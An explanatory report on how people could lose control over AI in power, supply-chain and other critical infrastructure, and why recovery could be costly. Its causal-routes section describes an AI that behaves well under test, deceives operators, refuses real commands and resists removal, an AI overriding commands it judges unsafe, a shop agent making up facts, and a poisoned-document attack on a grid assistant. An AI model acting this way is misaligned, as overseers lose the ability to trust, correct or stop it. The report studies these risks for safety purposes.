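# Loss of human control over AI in critical infrastructure, and what recovery would require

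## What AI controls in critical infrastructure, and what losing control means

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power, water, transport, communications, finance and food supply, whose failure would seriously harm safety, the economy or essential services. Their operators, which are companies and public bodies, automated much of the work decades ago. Some operators now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast, to advise staff and, in a few places, to change settings directly. Loss of control over AI means, roughly, that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it. How much harm that could do to a grid or a bank depends first on what the AI can change without anyone's approval. In the grid control rooms whose practices are public, the newest kind of AI can change very little.

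### The control loop

Most automatic equipment in infrastructure works as a control loop: measure something, decide on a correction, act, then check the result by measuring again.

Grid frequency is the standard example. Alternating current runs at 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls; when they draw less, it rises. Instruments measure the frequency and the flows on the lines to neighbouring grids. In a process called automatic generation control, a program works out how much more or less power the area should produce, divides the correction among the plants that can change their output, and sends each one a new target without a person approving it. The next reading, a few seconds later, shows whether the frequency has moved back.

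The automatic loop works only while some plants have output to spare. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* recounts that in the Texas cold spell of February 2021, winter demand reached 69 gigawatts, above the figure of 67 for an extreme winter. Plants were failing in the cold at the same time, and control-room staff had to order power cuts. So people run a second loop on top of the automatic one, over minutes and hours. Kroposki, who directs a power-systems centre at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, says staff see an alarm, recall a similar case, run a study or simulation, and then issue instructions to plants and substations. The AI tools now arriving in control rooms mostly help with the steps between the alarm and the instructions.

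The computers and networks that carry out these loops are called operational technology (OT). Unlike office IT, which handles email and invoices, OT monitors and moves physical equipment such as valves, breakers, pumps and turbines, so a wrong value can open a breaker rather than just cause a billing error that someone corrects later. The main official guidance on using AI in OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total. The guidance lists risks including process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety process. Drift is a fault in the loop's "decide" step, which slowly stops matching the plant, and bypassing a safety process is a fault in the "act" step.

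### Three kinds of automation

People use "AI" for at least three things in infrastructure, and arguments about control go wrong when they run together.

The automatic controls long used in infrastructure follow rules that an engineer wrote down, so an engineer can read the rules and work out what the controls will do. Examples include automatic generation control and protective relays, which disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

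Narrow machine learning fits a model to past data for one job. Grid companies use it to forecast demand, generation and prices, to predict outages, and to spot odd patterns in measurements. Kroposki points out that energy companies have used AI in some form for decades, starting with the if-then expert systems of the 1980s. Such a model can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, but it can only output a number or a label.

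General-purpose agents are a newer kind of AI system. An agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) connected to software tools, so that it can look things up, run programs and take several steps towards a goal. It might do a wide range of things, depending heavily on which tools someone has connected. Worries about losing control of AI are mostly about these agents.

### Four levels of authority

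Authority here means what an AI system can change without a person's approval, and how far and how fast it can change it. Four levels cover most cases, and they differ in where a person is involved in the control process.

- **The AI advises.** It measures and suggests; a person decides and acts with separate tools.
- **The AI acts after approval.** It prepares the action, and a person accepts or rejects it before anything moves.
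- **The AI acts under supervision.** It carries out its own decisions while a person watches and can step in.
- **The AI acts alone.** Nobody watches the individual decisions, or nobody could react in time if they did.

The level applies to each task rather than to a whole product, so the same agent might advise on maintenance schedules but act alone when it files the report. The level on paper also doesn't always match the real one. A person who approves everything because there is no time to read it has handed over more control than the procedure states. Kroposki gives a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, as a problem his laboratory wants AI to help with.

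### What runs at each level

Operators in grid control rooms mostly use general-purpose AI for advice. The best-described case is a system at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates grid reliability for much of the western United States. The account comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's report on a 2026 industry panel. Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, the vendor that built the system with CAISO, but CAISO's own representative presented the figures at the panel, which makes them somewhat more credible.

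CAISO now uses several AI agents in live operation to help review requests to take equipment out of service. It receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission lines, with about 3,000 outages active at any time, and reviewing each day of outages takes analysts around 40 hours. One agent writes a nightly report that flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. The nightly run covers roughly 500 requests in under eight minutes. Human reviewers make the final decisions and see the evidence behind each recommendation.

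Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents" in the system. They are autonomous in the sense that they start work when an event triggers them, without waiting for someone to ask. Khuhro describes them analysing, monitoring and advising, but not switching equipment. Their advice could still mislead people, for instance if the nightly report misses a dangerous combination of outages and the reviewer trusts it. When someone at the panel asked about missed events, the answer was to compare the AI's output with older methods and keep people as a second line of defence. Khuhro reports time savings but no error rates.

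The laboratories describe a similar role for AI. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) defines that role as assisting staff, automating repetitive tasks and putting raw data in context. According to Khuhro, even the future control room envisioned by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, keeps a person in the loop and retains manual control authority.

Some AI tools being designed for power grids would act once an operator approves. The National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control rooms, along with a companion tool for sorting alarms. In an example that Kroposki shows, the tool reports that measurements have stopped arriving and gives the operator a yes-or-no prompt to reset the communications link. It also prompts the operator to re-run a simulation when lines are overloaded, and to redispatch the generators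 when frequency is falling. The three prompts look alike on the screen, but a needless simulation wastes a few minutes, while a wrong redispatch changes the output of real power plants. The example is a demonstration and doesn't show that any control room has given an AI tool the authority to carry out such actions.

Outside the control room, AI already acts under supervision in some places. Google announced in 2018 that a machine-learning model was directly setting the cooling equipment in several of its data centres, while a conventional controller checked each setting against safety limits and staff could take over. The model did only this one job, and the evidence is an old announcement by the company that built it. It does show that the arrangement can work where temperatures change slowly and a mistake only makes a room too warm.

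The systems that act alone are mostly old or specialised. In the grid, they include relays and automatic generation control. Driverless metro lines have run for decades on fixed signalling logic. Trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them, and retailers' stock software sends routine orders to suppliers. Waymo's taxis drive on public roads without a driver, though remote staff can help when a car is stuck, and a stuck taxi is far less serious than a grid failure. Choi uses the comparison to make a point about acceptance, asking an audience of grid engineers whether they feel more comfortable in a Waymo or an Uber.

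In finance, general-purpose agents may already do more than advise, but the evidence is thin. The Hindustan Times wrote in November 2026 that several US banks were reportedly restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to stop them if they exceed their authority. Banks would have little need for these measures if the agents only wrote summaries, but the newspaper was relaying other reports and named neither the banks nor the agents' tasks.

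Across these sectors, the devices that act alone follow rules an engineer can read or do one narrow job, while the systems with the widest range of possible behaviour mostly write reports. Part of the reason is practical. Choi lists the obstacles in grids: confidentiality agreements restrict operators' data, so there is little to train on; a language model produces probable answers, which may violate the physical laws a grid obeys; rare emergencies may resemble nothing in the training data; and staff need a certification that no AI holds. Security rules are another obstacle, though accounts of them differ. Kroposki states that the North American rules currently allow no cloud service in this setting, but a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory researcher on Khuhro's panel cited demonstrated ways to build cloud-based control-room applications that comply.

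None of these obstacles looks permanent, and there is steady pressure to automate more. Kroposki says staff most need assistance during emergency operation, describes a fully automated version of eGridGPT as the next step, and lists "automation especially in emergency condition" among future control-room functions. Staff also have the least time to check what the AI proposes during an emergency.

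### What counts as losing control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly over how hard recovery has to be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described scenarios in which general-purpose AI comes to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". This left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 edition includes those cases by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

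*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* later treats this definition as limited to catastrophic and existential risks, but the quoted sentence is broader. It refers to the cost of regaining control and does not mention the harm done in the meantime. A regional utility could face an extreme cost without a global catastrophe.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs and whose 40 experts were appointed by the General Assembly, uses a lower threshold for loss of control. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a brief on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The brief treats control as lost once people are unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own, with no minimum cost, harm or duration. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose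 AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a similar definition.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tried to replace the single line with grades. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and arrived at three grades:

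- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The researchers do not count it as loss of control at all.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The other four fall here.

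Two of the 12 concern disruption of critical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues use another example to explain the bounded grade, in which an AI system locks administrators out of infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation. This is an awkward choice for infrastructure because the assessment applied that threshold to cyberattacks on data. For cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, as for floods and earthquakes, the threshold was $100 million. An AI fault that did $500 million of damage to a grid would therefore rank as a deviation, although the US government would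 have called a cyberattack with the same result a national-level event.

A second difficulty with the method is that persistence is hard to estimate from a written scenario, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence. They acknowledge that the proxy is imperfect and the boundaries inexact. Because both axes show the same measurement, the chart cannot distinguish between a disaster that nobody could stop and an equally expensive one that ended as soon as someone pressed a button.

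### One grid fault under three definitions

A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose a grid operator lets an AI agent set the output of a dozen gas plants, within fixed limits, while staff monitor it. On a hot afternoon the agent sets the output too low, and staff order it to stop. The main copy stops, but a backup copy that engineers installed to keep the service running during a computer failure takes over. It sends the plants the same targets, and parts of a city lose power.

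The fault could then develop in three ways. In version A, an engineer finds the backup after 40 minutes and disconnects it, at a cost of $60 million. In version B, the two copies keep restarting each other and overwriting the output limits, so the operator has to cut the control network and run the plants by telephone for two weeks, at a total cost of $600 million. Version C is the same as B, except that the bad settings spread to other controllers, equipment burns out, and regaining control of the grid takes four months and $5 billion. In version D, by contrast, the agent can only advise. Staff approve a bad recommendation, a $5 billion blackout follows, and they switch the agent off at the first attempt.

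| Version | UN panel | Safety Report, 2026 wording | Apollo Research's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 minutes, $60 million | Loss of control, if failing to stop it is enough | Not loss of control | Deviation |
| B: two weeks, $600 million | Loss of control | Arguable | Deviation by cost |
| C: four months, $5 billion | Loss of control | Loss of control | Bounded |
| D: bad advice, $5 billion | Not loss of control | Not loss of control | Bounded by cost, but not by the written description |

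The UN panel's wording does not make clear whether people must lose one of the three abilities or all of them, which matters for version A. Staff could not stop the agent, but the limits on the plants held, so in one sense they could still constrain it. Version B's classification depends on what "extremely costly" means, since the 2026 definition gives no figure, and on which costs count. Most of the $600 million might be losses from the blackout, with only a small part spent on regaining control. The dollar threshold puts version D in the same grade as version C, even though nobody in version D ever lost the ability to switch the agent off. No version comes close to strict loss of control, and it is hard to see how a fault confined to one grid could.

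*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control without the AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. This fits versions B and C well. In version C, the agent never runs the grid in any meaningful sense, and for four months the staff don't either.

The definitions also differ in how soon control-room staff can apply them. Twenty minutes into the fault, staff know that the stop command has failed, but they don't know whether they are in version A, B or C, because the three are identical so far. The figures needed to apply the other two definitions will arrive weeks or months later. The cost-based definitions are more useful for deciding in advance which scenarios deserve the most preparation, or for classifying incidents afterwards. Stix and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they describe loss of control as a creeping problem, in which it may be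 difficult to pinpoint when control was lost, and allow that some contained deviations may be early warnings of the more serious grades.

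## How an AI system comes to act against what people intended

The hypothetical gas-plant fault began when an agent set the output too low on a hot afternoon. The definitions of loss of control start from the failed stop command, but anyone trying to prevent the fault must also explain the bad setting. It has at least five possible causes. The agent's target may have been a poor proxy for the real goal. Conditions that afternoon may have been unlike anything in its training data. Several automated systems may have been reacting to one another. People may have given the agent more and more authority, in small steps that each made sense. Or the agent may have been working against its overseers. Corrupted inputs (false data or planted instructions) can trigger several of these.

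### When nothing has broken

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies a method from safety-critical industries that treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. Whoever must keep a process within safe limits relies on a mental picture of how it works, called the process model. A command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when not needed, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time.

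In the gas-plant case, the staff's process model was wrong because they didn't know about the second copy of the agent. The backup did what engineers had installed it to do, and no part failed.

Six of the 16 scenarios in the paper's main text are errors of this kind. People may be wrong about the AI's goals, whether it will keep behaving as well as it did in tests, or the conditions it now runs in. They may also overestimate its abilities, which is as dangerous as underestimating them if they give it a job it can't do. The analysis covers people supervising one process that contains AI, and leaves out interactions between separate AI systems. Its worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that monitors chats. The paper is useful as a list of places to look for problems, but it doesn't show how often each scenario happens.

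### A target that stands in badly for the goal

Suppose a company delivers groceries to 1,000 customers and tells an agent to minimise the average cost per customer served. A delivery costs 10 for 950 of them and 30 for the 50 who live far away, so the average is (950 × 10 + 50 × 30) / 1,000 = 11. If the agent drops the 50 remote customers, the average falls by 9% to 9,500 / 950 = 10, but those customers are left without groceries.

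The agent calculated correctly. Removing any customer who costs more than the average lowers the average, which is what the target rewards. With these numbers, the agent stops after removing the remote 50, because everyone left costs 10. Real costs vary more, so each removal lowers the average and leaves someone else above it. An agent that kept following the rule would eventually remove everyone except the customers who are cheapest to serve.

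The obvious fixes have problems. Minimising total cost is worse, since dropping any customer lowers the total. A rule that the agent must serve 98% of customers still lets it drop 20 of the 50 remote ones, which lowers the average to 10,400 / 980, or about 10.6. Minimising total cost plus a penalty for each unserved customer works as long as the penalty exceeds 30, but somebody has to set the penalty in advance. If it is set at 40 and a flood raises the cost of a remote delivery to 60, dropping those customers becomes worthwhile again, probably when they most need the food.

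Control engineers describe the same problem in general terms: the people in charge believe the AI optimises X, but its training rewarded a slightly different X′, and the tests didn't reveal the difference. A pilot test in a town centre, where every delivery costs 10, would show nothing wrong. The same problem occurs with targets set for people. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, leaves cancelled trains out of its punctuality figures, so turning a late train round before its last stops can improve the figures while passengers at those stops are left waiting.

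A milder case with AI comes from *Project Vend* (2025), in which the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let a language-model agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it lost money. Anthropic reports that it priced metal cubes below cost, gave some goods away, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

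For the second phase, the team used newer models and added another agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund or credit gives up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount may give up only part. The shop now made a profit in most weeks, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened despite the chief executive. Better tools and a requirement to check costs and delivery times before giving a quote seem to have helped more.

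The parallel with the delivery agent is loose, because nobody had trained the chief executive to minimise discounts. The figures are also Anthropic's own. Still, anyone tracking only the number of discounts would have seen a success. It is hard to tell from outside whether an AI controller has done anything similar in a real grid or delivery network, because operators seldom publish the exact targets they set.

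### Conditions outside the training data

A learned model reproduces patterns in past data. When conditions move outside those patterns, it still produces an answer, with nothing to mark it as a guess. Its demand forecast for an unprecedented cold spell, for example, is a number in megawatts, just like its forecast for an ordinary day. Staff who have relied on the model for years continue to do so, and the safety procedures they wrote for its earlier behaviour may not suit how it behaves in the new conditions.

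An AI system can act against what people intended when conditions differ from those in the data it learned from. The Texas cold spell of 2021, when electricity demand exceeded the figure for an extreme winter, is the kind of event that could cause this. A clearer example came in spring 2020, when lockdowns closed offices and factories. At several grid operators, demand forecasts based on earlier years were too high until staff corrected them. This kind of failure has therefore happened in infrastructure, but with narrow forecasting models, and with people between the forecast and the power plants. An agent that set plant output itself might have acted on the error.

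The AI can also change while the world stays the same. A supplier may update the model, or the model may keep learning from new data, so the staff's understanding of it becomes outdated even though nobody in the control room has changed anything. Changes in either the world or the AI can cause drift, a growing gap between what the system does and what people intend.

It's harder to tell where familiar conditions end for language-model agents. On 31 March 2025, the shop agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after giving an explanation that involved an April Fool's joke and a meeting that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but sees it as a sign that these models can be unpredictable over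 long stretches of work. Weeks of shopkeeping may well be unlike most of the model's training, though this is a guess.

### Automated systems reacting to one another

On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of the same program together erased the address of DynamoDB, a database that many online services depended on. Each copy was following its instructions. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, owns the database and explains how this happened in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

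DynamoDB runs behind a large and changing set of machines. Other programs find it by looking up its name in the DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the latest plan into the address book. They run independently in separate locations, so that the service can survive the failure of one. That night the following happened:

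1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true, and started work. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. Another Enactor picked up a recent one, applied it quickly and began its usual clean-up, deleting plans that were many generations old.
3. The slow Enactor reached the database's main entry and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
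4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which by then was the live one. Every address for the main entry disappeared, and the resulting inconsistency prevented all the Enactors from applying further plans.

The automation couldn't repair this, so staff had to. They located the fault within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours 37 minutes, but by then other automated systems had been disrupted. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and relies on the database to keep the leases current. Many had lapsed, and when the database came back, the program tried to renew them all. The work took so long that renewals timed out before they finished, and the program queued them again. Engineers had no procedure for this situation. They limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and the leases were restored about three hours after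 the database came back.

New servers then came into use before their network settings had fully arrived. A health-checking program tested them too early, took working equipment out of service, and put it back when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the health-checking program, which triggered more automatic removals until engineers turned off automatic removal. The main disruption lasted more than 14 hours. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

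AWS mentions no AI, and the comparison with AI holds only in part. AI agents could fail in the same way, with each program acting reasonably on what it had last checked and the timing between them causing the harm. The AWS programs followed fixed code, so engineers could reconstruct the sequence and identify the flaw, and AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide while it worked on a fix. A failure among language-model agents might be harder to reconstruct, because the agents may not make the same choice twice. Interaction between programs also caused harm in the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs amplified one another's sales. Of the five routes, this one has the clearest record in infrastructure, though the record comes from ordinary automation.

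The evidence for language-model agents comes from simulations. Several 2026 studies used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Every week, each firm decides how much to order from the next one up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, deliveries typically take two weeks, and both spare stock and unfilled orders cost money. Human players tend to overreact, so a small rise in sales leads to a large swing in orders at the factory, known as the bullwhip effect.

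In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent in charge of each of the four firms and ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model under identical conditions.

| Model, without extra help | Average total cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
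| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Long and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. They found that average costs were 33% lower than the students' for GPT-5 mini and 77% lower for Qwen-3, and up to 80% lower with better instructions, shared data and spending limits. The first two percentages imply that the student teams' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's most expensive run was well above that, so a firm that adopted it because of its average could occasionally have a season that went worse than a typical student game.

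To find where the variation came from, Long and colleagues used the same customer demand in every run. The variance of an order has two parts, one inherited from customer demand and one caused by the agent's own inconsistency, so fixing demand left only the agent's part. In trials with Qwen-3, the variance of a firm's weekly order across runs still tended to be larger than that of the firm below it in the chain, and it also tended to rise as the weeks went by. The retailer's orders barely differed between runs, but the factory's differed a great deal. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip".

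A common remedy for an unreliable component is redundancy, such as asking an AI agent several times and taking the majority answer. This didn't help here, with either 10 or 100 samples per decision. Long and colleagues attribute this to the agents having no stable ordering policy. The agents overreacted to backlogs or overlooked goods already on the way, and when copies share a mistake, a majority vote tends to repeat it.

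Something similar happened in Anthropic's shop when a customer proposed setting a price in advance for onions to be delivered in January. The shop agent and its AI chief executive were both ready to agree until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), another Beer Game study, found that the agents' decisions were steadier than human ones but short-sighted, and that the chain as a whole did worse when agents acted in their own interest. Sharing information helped. In Long and colleagues' trial, every model did better when given the current week's customer demand, but the more advanced models did worse with five weeks of history and analysis than with the current figure alone. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis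 and colleagues, 2026) measured how independently the agents worked and found only a weak link with cost. More autonomy helped firms nearer the factory but hurt those nearer the customer. A manufacturer looking only at its own accounts might therefore conclude that more autonomy saves money and miss the cost to firms at the other end of the chain.

A real supply chain involves far more than four firms and one decision a week, and it includes people who can make phone calls. The models in the table are also fairly small and date from 2025. Newer models may well have lower average costs, but it is less clear that their worst runs will improve as much, and those runs matter more for food or medicine.

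### Authority that grows by small, sensible steps

An AI system can end up in charge without anyone deciding to put it there. For example, an AI agent advises on maintenance requests for a year, and staff accept nearly all of its advice. The manager drops the approval step for the simplest requests. This saves hours and nothing goes wrong, so the manager drops it for the next category too. Meanwhile, staff get less practice at doing the work themselves.

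An agent that makes no serious mistakes in a trial may still make them regularly in use. If it makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 decisions, a trial of 200 decisions has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of showing none. An operator that lets the same agent decide 500 requests a day, roughly the number CAISO receives for generators, should expect a serious mistake every two days on average.

Trumpler and colleagues describe delegation as moving upwards. People first let AI systems carry out tasks, then choose the tasks, then break a goal into parts, and finally interpret the goal itself.

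Safety engineers know this pattern from other industries, but applying it to AI is still an argument by analogy. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* cites Nancy Leveson's finding that controls often decay because organisations grow complacent when no accident happens. Several weaknesses can build up this way before one event exposes them together. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which borrows the title of Leveson's book, adds that each weakening of oversight can make the next one easier.

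Andon Labs has quickly expanded its shop agents' authority as a deliberate experiment. In 2025 the agent had a fridge in one office and later machines in three cities, and a person had to make its purchases. In April 2026 a new agent called Luna took over a whole shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired them, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The surplus, which a shop can absorb, included candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026) and toilet seat covers (Shop Association, *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*). The reports cover only the first weeks, which is too short a time to judge the business.

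Several writers have extended the argument from one company to the whole economy. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning speeds up progress towards goals that are easy to measure more than towards other goals. Reported crime, for instance, is easier to reduce than actual crime. People hand over more decisions because the measured results keep improving, and eventually they can't use anything else to guide the economy. Christiano also described a more violent possibility, in which training produces systems that seek influence because doing so scores well. These systems would behave as intended until some shock set off more automation failures than people could recover from.

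The economist Robin Hanson objected that this is the familiar problem of hiring someone who knows more than you do, and that economists who study it have not found that smarter agents make it much worse. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the economists' models seldom include an agent far more capable than its employer, and usually assume contracts that courts can enforce, so they can't show whether Hanson is right. Christiano's point about measurement applies to some infrastructure goals more than others. It is much harder to measure whether a grid would survive a once-in-fifty-years winter than to measure blackouts, so an AI that had been cutting spare capacity would look efficient until such a winter came.

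Andrew Critch put more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his "production web", companies automate their management because automated companies outcompete the rest. They trade more and more with one another, in ways too fast and complex for boards or regulators to follow, and eventually use up resources people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Christiano objected in the comments that owners whose AI did what they wanted would not let this happen, so the underlying problem is AI that doesn't do what its owners want. Critch answered that the pressure doesn't depend on any particular company, because competitors will replace any company that holds back.

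*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends similar reasoning to governments and culture. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions need people less and people lose influence, even if no AI ever seeks power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this would happen if developers had learned to make AI systems do what their users intend at little extra cost, since people could then use loyal AI to look after their interests. The paper argues against relying on this because competition still penalises whoever keeps people involved. Good advice from loyal AI also doesn't restore the bargaining power people had when institutions needed them.

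These arguments are about where many small decisions could lead, and none of them is backed by evidence from infrastructure. Small decisions of this kind can be seen there, though. CAISO, for example, has added agents for one task after another, but so far the agents only advise.

### A system that works against its overseers

The delivery agent does harm, but it does not hide what it is doing. Anyone can read its customer list, and if staff change its target, it will deliver to the 50 remote customers again. A system working against its overseers would hide the list or reverse the staff's change.

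*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a scenario in which an AI has goals that differ from the intended ones. It can tell a test from real operation and behaves as intended during the test. Once in use, it carries out commands only when they serve its own goals or don't interfere with them, and it may manipulate the information that reaches staff. It might also exploit the check on who is giving an order by rejecting a real command as an impostor's. When the cause is a bad target or unfamiliar weather, staff can compare the AI's reports with what they wanted and correct the difference. In this scenario the reports may be false, so staff need another way to see what the equipment is doing.

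In another of the paper's scenarios, an AI refuses a command because it correctly judges that obeying would be dangerous. For example, staff might order a power line out of service, and the agent might refuse because a neighbouring line would overload. Even if the agent is right, its refusal looks the same to staff as a hostile one, and they now depend on an agent that obeys only when it agrees.

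The concern that an AI system could come to act against people's intentions in power, water or transport rests mainly on argument rather than past incidents. The closest incident, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, involved no physical equipment.

### Corrupted inputs

An attacker can influence a control room's decisions through an AI that only gives advice. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from the Australian science agency CSIRO, illustrate this with a hypothetical grid operator that buys an AI assistant to help staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and suppliers' advisories, and an attacker tampers with one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired member of staff,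 short of time and information, accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays containment.

Each step is believable, but the evidence for the whole chain is thin. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and counted 157 as relevant to new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 as relevant to the spread of AI failures between systems, where they call the evidence sparse. These counts show what researchers have written about, not how often such attacks or failures happen.

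False inputs can also cause the other failures even when the AI has no new flaw. If someone enters a delivery cost of 30 for an ordinary district, the delivery agent will drop that district too. An instruction hidden in a document can turn an agent against its overseers even if the agent has no aims of its own. During a poll to name the AI chief executive of Anthropic's shop, an employee claimed, without evidence, to have the support of a whole part of the company. The shop agent accepted the claim and then announced that a human colleague had won the job of chief executive. Anthropic says the trial's overseers had to wrest control back.

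A system can receive bad inputs without an attacker, as happened with ordinary automation during the AWS outage. The website where customers report problems had moved to another region, as designed. It relied on a separate system for account details and was built to bypass that system if requests failed. That night, the account system replied with invalid answers instead of failing, so the bypass did not activate. For almost three hours, the website blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases.

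## Why control, once lost, may be hard to regain

People could fail to stop a machine in time even if its off switch worked, because they also need to know when to use it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient can't stand up. Similarly, when a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but that wouldn't help them stop it if it had already finished.

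One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The process was slow enough for the owner to stop it on any day of those six months, but the owner didn't know there was a reason to.

Wiener advised making quite sure, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is the one people really want. The delivery agent that drops its remote customers shows how hard that can be. His warning also concerns the time before anyone intervenes. A further problem arises later, when people know that the AI has gone wrong and have a working off switch, but using it would cause more harm than they can bear.

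### The argument in six premises

1. People can't do without the service for long, so the operator can't shut everything down while it looks for the fault.
2. The staff, tools and procedures that ran the service before the AI are gone.
3. Events move faster than people can understand and correct them.
4. Vital systems depend on one another, so failures spread, and each system needs others in order to restart.
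5. Those who gain from the AI resist removing it.
6. A sufficiently capable AI might resist removal too.

The conclusion is that by the time people want control back, regaining it will be extremely costly or impossible.

The claim that recovery would be extremely costly needs much less support than the claim that it would be impossible. Interrupting an essential service with no working alternative is already expensive, and speed, interdependence and opposition raise the cost. Recovery is impossible only if the AI can defeat every attempt to remove it or people permanently lose the means to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a gradual loss of influence could remove those means without any disaster. It adds that handing over authority doesn't prove people have lost them, since people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for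 the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that every step in such an argument needs its own evidence, including the claims that intervention would fail and that recovery would fail. For example, evidence that an AI could cause a blackout doesn't show that people couldn't restore power.

### How far the premises hold today

People need the service whether or not AI runs it, so operators can't stop most of it for weeks. They can stop part of it for hours. In Texas in 2021, staff cut power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

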